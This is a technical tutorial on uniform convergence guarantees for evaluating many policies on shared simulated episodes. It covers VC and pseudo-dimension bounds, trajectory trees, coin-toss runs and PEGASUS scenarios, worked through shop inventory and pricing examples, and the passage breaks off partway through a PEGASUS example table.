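# Evaluating many policies on shared simulated episodes: uniform convergence guarantees and their limits

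## What does it mean to evaluate a whole class of policies at once?

Policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision rule, or policy, performs in an environment. With a simulator, the usual method is to run the policy through many simulated episodes and average the results. Evaluating a single policy requires only that one average to be accurate, but choosing the best of a thousand policies requires all thousand averages to be accurate at the same time, because the policy with the highest average may have scored well by luck. Theorems that guarantee this simultaneous accuracy are called uniform convergence theorems. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the founding results in 1971, and *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) extended the theory to policies that make a sequence of decisions.

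### A shop and its simulator

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. One example is a shop that sells one product, simplified from the model in *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, Ma and Xin, 2024). Each morning the owner checks the stock and places an order, which arrives before the shop opens. Customers then ask for a random amount between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest possible daily demand. If the stock runs out, customers wait for the next delivery, so the stock level can be negative. Each unit left over in the evening costs h and each unit owed to a customer costs b, where h and b are between 0 and 1. The state is the stock level, the action is the size of the order, and a lower cost means a higher reward.

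Now suppose that demand also depends on whether a competitor is running a promotion, which the owner cannot see. The state then has a hidden part, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP together with a distribution over observations for each state. The owner can act only on the history of stock levels, orders and sales.

A policy maps such a history to the next action, possibly with some randomness, and a policy class is any set of policies. Xie and colleagues study three standard classes of stock-control policy. A base-stock policy orders enough every morning to bring stock up to the same level S. An (s, S) policy waits until stock has fallen to s and then orders up to S, which makes sense when each order carries a fixed charge. A time-varying base-stock policy has a separate level for each day.

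Kearns and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a generative model, meaning a program that takes any state and action and returns a random next state, an observation and a reward. Each use of this program is a simulator call. The program exposes the hidden state to whoever runs it, but the policy under test must still act on observations alone. In their example of a lift, the simulator can track every rider's waiting time, while the controller knows only which call buttons people have pressed. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, compares this access with weaker kinds. A local simulator can return only to states it has already visited, and in online learning the learner can only start a new episode and play it through.

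### Return, value and the horizon

The return is the total reward of one episode. The value of a policy π, written V(π), is its expected return, averaged over the start state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. Fixing the start state or its distribution matters once the class is restricted, because one policy in the class may be best from a full shelf and another from an empty one. Without a common starting point, there would then be no single best policy.

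If the shop's episode lasts H days, orders carry no fixed charge, and each day's reward is (1 − cost)/H, then every base-stock policy with a level between 0 and 1 has a return between 0 and 1. Li uses the same normalisation, which keeps the formulas below short.

Many problems have no natural last day. The usual remedy is to discount: the reward at step t counts with weight γ^t, for some γ below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and R, everything from step H onwards can add at most

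γ^H·R + γ^(H+1)·R + … = γ^H·R/(1 − γ).

Setting this equal to a tolerated error ε and solving for H gives

H = ln(R/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, returns can reach 10. A simulation that stops after 44 steps misses less than 0.1 of the return, and one that stops after 88 steps misses less than 0.001. This bound on the cut-off error is known in advance and is the same for every policy. Kearns and colleagues therefore split the error allowance, half for the cut-off and half for chance variation between episodes. They exclude infinite sums without discounting, which have no such cut-off.

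### One policy named in advance

Let V̂(π) be the average return of π over m independent episodes. For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|V̂(π) − V(π)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

A sample of m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) episodes is enough to keep the probability of failure below δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 740 episodes. This bound does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the simulator. (For returns between 0 and some larger Vmax, ε becomes ε/Vmax, so the discounted problem above needs 100 times as many episodes for the same absolute error.) The bound does require that the episodes be independent and that the evaluator choose π without looking at them.

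Choosing the policy with the highest observed success rate breaks the condition on how π was chosen. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the evaluator runs each one on 100 separate episodes. Each observed success rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the highest of the 1,000 has an expected value of about 0.66. A policy named in advance has less than a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in 66 or more episodes, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 policies does so is about 60%.

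For 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.136. An evaluator who applies that margin to a winning policy with 66 successes will report a success rate between 0.52 and 0.80, which excludes the true rate of 0.5. The inequality's guarantee holds for a policy chosen independently of the data, but the evaluator used these episodes to choose the winner.

If all the policies had faced the same 100 episodes, their errors would have tended to rise and fall together, and the winner's advantage would usually have been smaller. If all 1,000 policies had behaved identically, the advantage would have vanished. But sharing episodes doesn't always shrink the advantage, so a guarantee has to hold for whichever policy wins.

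### All policies in a finite class

The simplest such guarantee takes one more step. Call a batch of episodes bad for π if V̂(π) misses V(π) by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of the n policies in the class has a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mε²) of meeting a bad batch. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

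P(the batch is bad for some policy) ≤ 2n·exp(−2mε²),

and this is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, about 2,120 episodes suffice for 1,000 policies, compared with 740 for one policy and 3,500 for a million. Increasing precision raises the number of episodes m much faster than adding policies does, since halving ε quadruples m whatever the size of the class.

In the failed selection above, the margin that covers all 1,000 policies at 100 episodes is 0.23. The winner's interval then runs from 0.43 to 0.89, which contains the policy's true value but is so wide that it is nearly useless.

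The union bound holds even when the events depend on one another, so a single batch of episodes can serve the entire class. The episodes must be independent, but the policies' results on them need not be. Testing 1,000 policies separately, with 2,120 episodes each, would take more than two million episodes. Kearns and colleagues treat separate testing as a straw man for this reason, since the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to n, the number of policies, while the size of a shared batch grows with ln n.

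A scenario is a start state together with all the random numbers of an episode. In the shop, customers' demand does not depend on the owner's orders, so one sequence of daily demands is enough to score any policy. Sharing a scenario is harder in most simulators, because the action affects the next state and two policies that act differently early on soon reach different states. Kearns and colleagues handle this with trajectory trees, which are simulated trees that branch on every action.

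Accuracy across the class also settles how good the selected policy is. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and π* the one with the highest value. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest estimate. One ε allows for the simulation overestimating the selected policy, and the other allows for it underestimating the best policy. With ε = 0.05, the selected policy is at most 0.10 worse than the best in the class. Real searches often stop short of the highest estimate. If a search ends within ε′ of it, the selected policy is at most 2ε + ε′ worse than the best in the class (Bartlett and Tewari, *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*).

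The chosen policy is compared only with the best policy in the class. Xie and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which is the loss from choosing on limited data, from approximation error, which is the gap between the best policy in the class and the best policy of any kind. For example, if each order carries a large fixed charge, a base-stock policy that orders every morning will be expensive, and simulating more episodes won't change that.

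### Classes with infinitely many policies

A base-stock level can be any real number between 0 and 1, so the class is infinite and the bound with ln(2n/δ) cannot be used without modification.

Rounding sometimes extends the finite-class bound to a continuum of policies. Moving the level S by 0.01 changes each day's cost by at most 0.01, and every level is within 0.01 of one of the fifty levels 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99. If the estimates for those fifty are accurate to within 0.03, the estimate for every level is accurate to within 0.05, because rounding adds at most 0.01 in the estimate and 0.01 in the true value. By the finite-class bound, this requires about 4,200 episodes.

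Approximating the class with a grid of policies fails for (s, S) policies. For any grid, however fine, Xie and colleagues construct a demand pattern on which every policy on the grid does badly while a policy between the grid points does well. Their demands alternate between 1 and a very small amount, and the good policy reorders exactly every second day. For a grid with spacing 0.02, the good policy's average daily cost is 0.0025, while every (s, S) policy on the grid averages at least about 0.17 over a long horizon.

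A more robust idea is to count how many different results the class can produce on a finite batch of episodes. For example, the return might be 1 if the shop gets through the episode without running short and 0 otherwise. Under a base-stock policy, the shop runs short exactly when the episode's highest daily demand exceeds S. As S rises from 0 to 1, failures among m episodes turn into successes in order of peak demand, lowest first, so the infinitely many policies in the class produce at most m + 1 different patterns of success and failure.

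The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension turns this observation into a measure of complexity. A class of two-valued functions shatters a set of k inputs if it can produce all 2^k labellings of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The shop's success functions have VC dimension 1. An episode with peak demand 0.6 is a success at S = 0.7 and a failure at S = 0.5, so the class shatters one episode. With two episodes, such as those peaking at 0.4 and 0.6, no level succeeds on the higher peak and fails on the lower, so the class cannot shatter two. Intervals on a line, which label a point by whether it lies inside, have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two distinct points but no three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

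Sauer's lemma connects the dimension to the count. If a class has VC dimension d, the number of labellings it can produce on m inputs is at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, and e ≈ 2.718. Ten points have 1,024 conceivable labellings. Intervals produce 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of them, exactly the number that the lemma allows. Up to d inputs the count can double with each new one, and after that it grows only like a power of m.

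That is slow enough for the count to take the place of n. Write G(2m) for the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2m inputs. The VC inequality, in the form that *A second look at the theory of generalization* gives, is

P(some estimate misses by more than ε) ≤ 4·G(2m)·exp(−ε²m/8).

The 2m appears because the proof compares the real batch with an imaginary second batch of the same size. When d is finite, G grows like a power of m while the other factor shrinks exponentially, so the product goes to zero. For the shop's success functions, with ε = δ = 0.05, the product falls below δ at about 51,000 episodes. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* state that, in supervised learning, a class is learnable from examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that the number of examples required is proportional to the dimension.

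### Pseudo-dimension

Most returns take more than two values. To define pseudo-dimension for them, we set a threshold for each input and record only whether the function's value is above or below it. A class of real-valued functions shatters k inputs if there are k thresholds, one per input, for which the class produces all 2^k patterns of above and below. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. For two-valued functions, it equals the VC dimension.

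Take a single day in the shop with h = b = 1, so that the cost is the distance between the stock level and the demand. Let one episode have demand 0.4 and another 0.6, and set both thresholds at 0.15. Four stock levels then produce all four patterns:

| Stock level | Cost at demand 0.4 | Cost at demand 0.6 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | below, above |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | below, below |
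| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | above, below |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | above, above |

No three episodes can be shattered. For each episode, the stock levels whose cost stays below the threshold form an interval. The six endpoints of three intervals cut the line into at most seven pieces, and the pattern cannot change within a piece, so there are at most seven patterns. Shattering three episodes would take eight. The same argument works for episodes of any length, because the average cost of a base-stock policy is a convex function of S, and the levels at which a convex function stays below a threshold always form an interval. Xie and colleagues conclude that the class has pseudo-dimension at most 2, regardless of episode length.

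With pseudo-dimension d and returns between 0 and 1, the uniform convergence bound that Bartlett and Tewari use becomes

P(some estimate misses by more than ε) ≤ 8·(32e/ε)^(2d)·exp(−ε²m/64).

Setting d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05 gives about 894,000 episodes for the base-stock class, compared with 4,200 from the rounding argument. Some of the difference arises because the bound covers every class of pseudo-dimension 2 and every distribution of episodes, and some comes from loose constants (Bartlett and Tewari say that they use a weak form of the known results). The formula is unsuitable for choosing the number of episodes in a simulation study, but it is useful for showing that m grows roughly in proportion to d/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of policies or states.

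Counting parameters is a poor substitute for working out the dimension, as the three stock-control classes show. Xie and colleagues bound the expected value of the largest gap, over all policies in a class, between true average daily cost and estimated cost:

| Policy class | Parameters | Pseudo-dimension of the costs | Expected largest gap, m episodes of H days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock | 1 | at most 2 | of order √(1/m) |
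| (s, S) | 2 | at most of order log H | at most of order √(log H/m) |
| Time-varying base-stock, no fixed charge | about H | at least H | of order √(1/m) |

The two-parameter class gets harder as episodes get longer, as a nearly matching lower bound confirms. The class with a parameter for every day does not, even though its pseudo-dimension is at least H. Suppose that each of H episodes has demand of 1 on a single day, different for each episode, and 1/2 on all the others. The owner can set each day's level to 1/2 or 1, and so decide separately for each episode whether the shop runs short on its busy day. The class therefore shatters all H episodes, but running short on one day adds only 1/(2H) to the average cost when b = 1. Any crossing of the threshold counts toward pseudo-dimension, however small it is. Xie and colleagues get the better bound from fat-shattering dimension, a variant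 that counts only crossings by at least a stated margin.

All of these bounds use the dimension of the functions that map an episode's randomness to a return. Published dimensions for policy classes usually describe the decision rule, which maps what the agent has observed to an action. For a choice between two actions, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) lists d + 1 for linear rules on d features, order 2^L·log d for decision trees of depth L, and order Lp·log p for neural networks with L layers, p parameters and piecewise linear activations. Kearns and colleagues extend the measure to policies that randomise. They give the policy an extra random number r between 0 and 1 and let it take the first action whenever r is at most the probability it assigns to that action. The policy is then deterministic, and the VC dimension of the converted class equals the pseudo-dimension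 of the original action probabilities. In a one-step problem with two actions, the decision rule almost determines the return. Over many steps, each action changes what the policy observes next, so using a bound on the complexity of the decisions to bound the complexity of the returns requires a further argument about the simulator.

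## How can one batch of simulated experience score every policy in a class?

In supervised learning, a single labelled example tests every hypothesis. A thousand spam filters can each classify the same email, because their answers don't change it. In a sequential problem, if one policy offers a discount on the first day and a second charges full price, the rest of the first policy's episode shows what happens after a discount, which is of little use for judging the second. Kearns and colleagues give two ways to reuse simulated experience across policies. Trajectory trees need a simulator that can return to a state it has already reached and try another action, while random trajectories need only complete runs from the start state.

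### Building a tree and running policies through it

Suppose the shop owner now sets prices instead of ordering stock. Each morning she either charges full price or offers a discount, and a discount may prompt her competitor to start a promotion. She can't see whether the promotion is on, only whether the street is busy or quiet. Each day's reward is her takings, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.5. An episode lasts two days, so returns lie between 0 and 1.

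The root of the tree holds the start state (no promotion) and the first observation (busy). The evaluator calls the simulator twice from that state, once for each action. Each call returns a next state and an observation, which go into a new child node, and a reward, which goes on the link to that node. The evaluator then does the same from each child. Six calls complete a two-day tree, for example:

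| Call | Made from | State | Action | Next state | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | no promotion | full price | no promotion | busy | 0.3 |
| 2 | root | no promotion | discount | promotion | quiet | 0.4 |
| 3 | full-price child | no promotion | full price | promotion | quiet | 0.2 |
| 4 | full-price child | no promotion | discount | no promotion | busy | 0.4 |
| 5 | discount child | promotion | full price | promotion | quiet | 0.1 |
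| 6 | discount child | promotion | discount | no promotion | busy | 0.2 |

A policy that always discounts follows calls 2 and 6 and earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Another policy discounts when the street is busy and charges full price when it is quiet. It also starts with call 2, but then observes a quiet street, charges full price (call 5) and earns 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Policies that open at full price use call 1 and then call 3 or 4. At each node, the policy receives only the history of observations, actions and rewards along its path. The same six calls therefore give a return for every deterministic policy, including policies devised after the evaluator made the calls. The estimate V̂(π) is the average of π's returns over m such trees.

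Calls 1 and 3 have the same inputs but different results because each node gets a fresh draw. Reusing one stored result whenever a state and action recur would take fewer simulator calls, but it can bias the estimates. For example, a machine that survives each day with probability 1/2 survives two days with probability 1/4, but if the evaluator reused the first day's draw on the second, the probability would be 1/2. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) describes a tree as one deterministic environment sampled from a random one, and makes the same point about trees that use one sampled transition at several time steps.

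### Independent trees, dependent policies

If a policy π is chosen before any tree is built, its return on a tree has the same distribution as its return in an ordinary simulated episode. The order of the simulator calls doesn't affect the distribution of the finished tree, so the evaluator could make the H calls along π's path first, as in an ordinary episode, and then fill in the rest. The m trees come from separate calls, so π's m returns are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality applies just as if the evaluator had run π alone m times.

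The returns of two different policies on the same tree usually depend on each other. Both policies in the example used call 2, so an unlucky draw there would have hurt both. The union bound allows for this, as it did for shared episodes. Theorem 3.1 of Kearns and colleagues follows: for a class of n policies, all n estimates are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

m = O((Vmax/ε)²·log(n/δ)).

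With a fixed horizon and returns between 0 and 1, this is the previous section's finite-class bound with trees in place of episodes, so 2,120 trees are enough for 1,000 policies at ε = δ = 0.05. The theorem also covers randomised policies. Such a policy assigns a probability to each path through the tree, and its score is the probability-weighted average return over the paths.

### From labelled nodes to returns

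For an infinite class, the proof has to bound the complexity of the policies' returns using the complexity of their decisions. If the policies are deterministic and choose between two actions, each one is a two-valued function of histories, and the class has a VC dimension, d.

The proof starts by counting the places where a policy has to make a decision. A tree of depth H has 1 + 2 + … + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1 of them, so m trees contain fewer than m·2^H histories. Think of each policy as labelling every one of these histories with an action. Two policies that assign the same labels throughout follow the same paths and earn the same return on every tree. Conversely, if two policies earn different returns on some tree, they must have labelled at least one history differently. The number of different lists of m returns is therefore no larger than the number of labellings, and by Sauer's lemma that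 number is at most

(em·2^H/d)^d.

This usually overcounts, but the argument still holds. The two-day tree has three decision nodes and eight possible labellings, but only four paths, because a label on a node the policy never reaches has no effect.

Now suppose that the class shatters m trees, in the sense used for pseudo-dimension, so that the policies' returns produce all 2^m patterns of above and below. Each labelling fixes all m returns and so produces only one pattern, which means that

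2^m ≤ (em·2^H/d)^d.

Taking logarithms to base 2 and dividing by d gives

m/d ≤ H + log₂(e·m/d).

The left side grows in proportion to m and the right side only logarithmically, so m/d cannot exceed H by much. For H = 10 the largest possible m is about 15d, for H = 20 about 26d, and for H = 40 about 47d. Hence the pseudo-dimension of the return functions, written D below, is O(H·d). A tree has exponentially many nodes, but only the logarithm of their number enters the bound, and that logarithm is about H. (Kearns and colleagues use a variant of the definition with one threshold for all trees, which may change from policy to policy. This multiplies their count by at most m·2^H and leaves the order of the result unchanged.)

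The last step is a standard uniform convergence theorem for bounded real-valued functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over the whole class is at most of order

Vmax·√((D·log(m/D) + log(1/δ))/m).

In a discounted problem, half of the error allowance goes to rewards beyond the bottom of the tree, so the evaluator sets this expression equal to ε/2. Substituting D = O(H·d) gives Theorem 3.2:

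m = O((Vmax/ε)²·(H·VC(Π) + log(1/δ))).

The theorem omits a logarithmic factor that appears in the derivation. When m is as large as the theorem requires, m/D is of order (Vmax/ε)², so log(m/D) is of order log(Vmax/ε). The H·VC(Π) term should be multiplied by this factor. For an error of 5% of Vmax, the natural logarithm of (Vmax/ε)² is about 6. The omission matters when calculating a specific value of m, but it doesn't change how m grows with the horizon or the VC dimension.

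Suppose the owner discounts whenever a weighted sum of four observed quantities exceeds a cut-off. The class of all such rules has five parameters and VC dimension 5. Over H = 10 days, the return functions have pseudo-dimension at most 76, and the explicit bound that Bartlett and Tewari use requires about 29 million trees at ε = δ = 0.05. At roughly 2,000 simulator calls per tree, that is about 60 billion calls. Much of this figure comes from constants in the bound, as with the stock-control classes.

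### Random choices and larger sets of actions

The labelling argument requires each policy to assign one definite action to each history, which a policy that discounts with probability 0.3 does not do. Kearns and colleagues therefore use the conversion from the previous section, which makes the policy deterministic by comparing that probability with a random number r. To run converted policies through a tree, the evaluator must also store a separate r at each node, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The policy receives this r as part of the observation.

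Suppose one node holds r = 0.6 and discounting is the first action. At that node, a policy that discounts with probability 0.3 charges full price, and one that discounts with probability 0.7 offers the discount. Both policies reuse the same r, just as they reuse the same simulated outcomes. Over many trees, each policy discounts with its intended probability. The converted policies are deterministic functions of an enlarged history, so Theorem 3.2 applies, with the pseudo-dimension of the original action probabilities replacing the VC dimension.

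The evaluator could instead leave the tree unchanged and average over all its paths, as in the finite case. Kearns and colleagues note that this gives a very similar guarantee. Averaging also removes the noise from the policy's random choice of actions, but it may require examining the whole tree for each policy, whereas evaluating the converted policy requires only one path.

Problems with more than two actions reduce to the two-action case. With four prices, the owner's choice becomes two successive yes-or-no decisions. After the first, the state only records the answer, and the policy gets no observation or reward until it has made the second decision. A ten-day problem with four prices becomes a 20-step problem with two actions. In general, 2^k actions multiply the horizon by k. In a discounted problem, the discount factor per step becomes γ^(1/k), so the relative weights of the days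 stay the same.

### What a tree costs

The number of trees is modest for a finite class, but each tree is large. With two actions, a complete tree takes 2 + 4 + … + 2^H = 2^(H+1) − 2 calls. Separate testing of n policies takes n·H calls for every run per policy. Both methods need the same m, because the union bound is the same either way, so the comparison comes down to one tree against one run of each policy:

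| Horizon | Calls for one complete tree | Calls for one run of each of 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 8,190 | 12,000 |
| 13 | 16,382 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 20,000 |

Trees need less simulation than testing each policy separately up to a horizon of 12, and more from 13 onwards. The crossover rises slowly as the class grows, so with a million policies trees need less simulation up to a horizon of 23. It falls quickly as the number of actions grows, and is only 6 with four actions and 1,000 policies. For an infinite class, separate testing would never finish.

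A class of policies may not need much of a complete tree. If every policy opens with a discount, none of them reaches the half of the tree that follows a full-price opening. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, therefore sample only the state-action pairs that some policy in the class can reach. In Li's statement of the algorithm, the evaluator repeatedly looks for an unsampled pair that is reachable in the tree so far, and stops when none are left.

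To measure the saving, Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can together reach at any single step, over all deterministic environments. A pruned tree takes at most H times the spanning capacity in calls. Each policy reaches one pair per step, so the capacity is never larger than the number of policies. For 1,000 policies and a horizon of 20, a pruned tree therefore takes at most 20,000 calls, the same as separate testing, and the disadvantage in the last rows of the table disappears.

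Some very large classes have a small spanning capacity. In one of their examples, each policy takes action 1 in one state, different for each policy, and action 0 everywhere else. There are as many policies as states, but a run can leave the all-zeros path only once, so the capacity is H + 1. With a horizon of 20, a tree needs at most 420 calls instead of two million. Their analysis counts simulator calls, not computing time, and it may be hard to work out which pairs are reachable for a complicated class.

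When there are few states, branches can also share samples. Suppose one draws a single sample for each combination of state, action and time step. An episode visits only one state at each step, so it never uses the same sample twice. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues call such a collection of samples a world. With 50 states, two actions and 20 steps, a world takes 2,000 simulator calls. The researchers use worlds to reinterpret certainty equivalence, an older method that estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then computes the best policy for the estimated model. They show that, given N samples for each combination, certainty equivalence implicitly averages over all the worlds one can assemble by picking one sample for each. Because these worlds can share samples, they depend on one another, and the proof therefore uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent variables.

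### Building only what the search visits

Kearns and colleagues suggest a way to reduce simulator calls without knowing which states are reachable. The evaluator starts with m trees, each containing only a root, and a search procedure proposes one policy at a time. To score a policy, the evaluator follows it through each tree. At each step, it reuses the stored result if the next node already exists; otherwise, it calls the simulator once and stores the result. Each policy requires at most H calls per tree, and fewer if it behaves like earlier ones.

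With 2,120 trees and a horizon of 20, a search that tries 50 policies makes at most about 2.1 million calls. Complete trees would take 4.4 billion. (If the simulator accepts its random numbers as an input, the evaluator can store those numbers instead of the tree.)

Building the trees lazily doesn't weaken the guarantee. The parts that exist have the same distribution as the corresponding parts of a complete tree, and the missing parts don't affect the returns of the policies tried so far. The result is the same as if the evaluator had built complete trees at the start and looked at only a few of their branches. But m must still be large enough for the whole class. A search that tried 50 policies out of 1,000 chose most of them after seeing earlier scores, and with other trees it might have tried a different 50. Setting n = 50 in the bound would repeat the mistake of treating a policy chosen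 from the data as if the evaluator had named it in advance.

For policies whose action probabilities depend smoothly on some parameters, Kearns and colleagues replace step-by-step local search with gradient ascent. To estimate the gradient on a tree, the evaluator picks a random depth, with shallow depths more likely according to the discount factor, and follows the current policy down to it. It then tries each action once from that point, following the current policy to the bottom each time. The difference between the returns shows which action probabilities to raise. With two actions, this takes time proportional to H, and the estimate is unbiased and has bounded variance.

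The search can be long even when each step takes little computation. Kearns and colleagues describe a tree in which only one leaf carries a reward. A policy that acts at random needs on the order of 2^H attempts to find that leaf, and until it does, the gradient estimates are all zero. They recommend the gradient method mainly for problems with many intermediate rewards, or for improving a policy that is already good. Their uniform convergence theorem guarantees an accurate score for whatever policy the search returns, but that policy may be far from the best in the class.

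### Runs with random actions

A program can return to Tuesday morning and try the other price, but a real shop can't. The long version of the paper gives a method that doesn't require going back. It needs only m runs from the start state, with each action chosen by a fair coin flip, and a record of the observations, actions and rewards, but not the hidden states.

To score a deterministic policy, the evaluator keeps the runs in which the policy would have taken the recorded action after the recorded history at all H steps. The estimate is the average return of those runs. The evaluator keeps only the runs with H discounts for the policy that always discounts, but keeps runs with many different price sequences for one that reacts to a busy street.

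At each step the coin matches the policy's choice with probability 1/2, whatever happened before, so a run of H steps agrees with any given policy with probability 2^−H. The runs that agree have the same distribution as runs of the policy itself, because choosing actions by coin flip multiplies the probability of every history the policy could produce by 2^−H, and this common factor cancels when we keep only those runs. For H = 10, about one run in 1,024 can be used to evaluate a given policy.

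*Learning from Scarce Experience* describes the reuse in this work as partial, since each policy's estimate draws only on the experience consistent with that policy. Within a tree, too, a policy with a horizon of 10 uses only 10 of the 2,046 calls. The experience is reusable because each call or run counts for every policy that agrees with it. For policies that randomise, one can weight each run by the probability that the policy would choose the run's actions, divided by the probability that the coin would.

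For a finite class, the proof of Theorem 5.5 has two parts. Kearns and colleagues first show that, with high probability, every policy keeps at least half as many runs as expected, which is m/2^(H+1). They then apply the familiar argument for independent runs to the ones that each policy keeps. The theorem requires

m > 2^(H+3)·(Vmax/ε)²·log(2n/δ).

Apart from constants, that is the bound for trees multiplied by 2^H. But a run takes only H calls, while a tree takes about 2^(H+1), so the two methods need similar amounts of simulation. To keep an average of 2,120 runs per policy at H = 10, the evaluator needs about 2.2 million random runs, or 22 million calls, while 2,120 complete trees take 4.3 million calls. Without the ability to go back, the evaluator therefore needs about H/2 times as many calls here, plus some extra runs in case some policies keep fewer than the average.

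### Why the infinite-class bound is so much larger

For an infinite class of deterministic policies with two actions, Theorem 5.9 of Kearns and colleagues requires

m = O((2^H·Vmax/ε)²·(VC(Π)·log H·(H + log(Vmax/ε)) + log(1/δ))).

The leading factor is now 2^(2H) instead of 2^H. At H = 10 it has grown from about a thousand to about a million.

The complexity of the class is not the cause. The two-valued functions that record whether a policy agrees with a run have VC dimension O(VC(Π)·log H), by the same labelling argument as for trees. This is smaller than the corresponding dimension for trees, since a run contains only H decision points and a tree contains almost 2^H. Kearns and colleagues also need only a factor of 2^H to account for the number of runs that each policy keeps.

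The extra factor comes from estimating the returns. Let acc(π) be 1 if π agrees with a run and 0 otherwise, and let r be the run's return. The value of π is the expected value of 2^H·acc(π)·r over all random runs, so estimating it within ε requires estimating the average of acc(π)·r within ε/2^H. The uniform convergence theorem used here needs a number of samples proportional to one over the square of the accuracy, so the number of samples grows as 2^(2H)/ε². The proof for finite classes avoids this by working only with the runs that agree with each policy, where an accuracy of ε is enough.

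The uniform convergence theorem accounts for the range of acc(π)·r but not for how rarely it differs from zero. For returns between 0 and 1, the quantity 2^H·acc(π)·r can be as large as 2^H, but its variance is at most 2^H because it is zero in all but one run in 2^H. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range. For 1,000 policies with H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.2 billion runs, while Bernstein's requires about 8.8 million. Jia and colleagues rely on the same small variance when they state that on the order of A^H·log n/ε² runs are enough for a finite class with A actions and returns of at most 1.

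*Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* extends the argument based on Bernstein's inequality to infinite classes. It measures complexity by covering numbers, which count how many policies are needed to approximate the whole class, and obtains a smaller sample size than Kearns and colleagues. It attributes the improvement to using every run to estimate every policy, while their estimates use only a subset. That can help when policies randomise, but not when a deterministic policy is evaluated on coin-toss runs, because every run that disagrees with the policy gets a weight of zero. In that case the improvement has to come from the inequality, and the second factor of 2^H in Theorem 5.9 looks like a product of the proof. The first factor remains under either inequality, since only one coin-toss run in 2^H agrees with the policy.

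## What changes when the simulator's random numbers are fixed in advance?

A complete trajectory tree grows exponentially with the horizon, and only one in 2^H coin-toss runs is useful for evaluating a given policy. *PEGASUS* (Policy Evaluation-of-Goodness And Search Using Scenarios; Ng and Jordan, 2000) avoids both problems by assuming slightly more about the simulator. A generative model draws its own random numbers as it needs them, whereas in PEGASUS the evaluator draws all the numbers for an episode before it starts and reuses them for every policy.

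### The simulator as a deterministic function

PEGASUS replaces the generative model with a deterministic function g that takes a state, an action and a random number p, and returns the next state. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the next state has the same distribution as in the original simulator. For example, if an action leads to state A with probability 1/3 and to state B with probability 2/3, g can return A when p ≤ 1/3 and B otherwise. When a step needs several random draws, p is a list of numbers.

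Most simulation programs already contain such a function. If a program calls a random number generator a limited number of times per step, the programmer only has to turn those calls into inputs. A physical test rig doesn't provide g, even if engineers can reset it to any position, because they can't give it the same random disturbances twice.

The same environment can have many different versions of g. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) construct one for environments with finitely many states. They draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible next state, add it to the logarithm of that state's probability, and move to the state with the largest sum. This gives each next state its correct probability, just as a threshold on a single p does.

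Ng and Jordan describe the change as a transformation of the POMDP. Each state of the new problem is a list (s, p₁, p₂, …) of the old state and all the random numbers still to come. Taking action a leads with certainty to (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …). The only randomness left is in the start state, and every policy has the same value as before. The evaluator draws m start states (the scenarios), runs each policy from all of them for H steps, and averages its returns.

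### Two prices on two scenarios

Take the shop owner who each morning charges full price or offers a discount. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that her competitor sees her price and then decides whether to run a promotion that day. The competitor ran no promotion on the day before the episode. The following table defines g and the rewards:

| Competitor yesterday | Owner's price today | Promotion today if | Takings without promotion | Takings with promotion |
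|---|---|---|---|---|
| no promotion | full price | p ≤ 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| no promotion | discount | p ≤ 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| promotion | full price | p ≤ 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| promotion | discount | p ≤ 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The evaluator draws two scenarios of two days each and runs two policies on them:

| Scenario | p₁, p₂ | Always discount | Always full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.70 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
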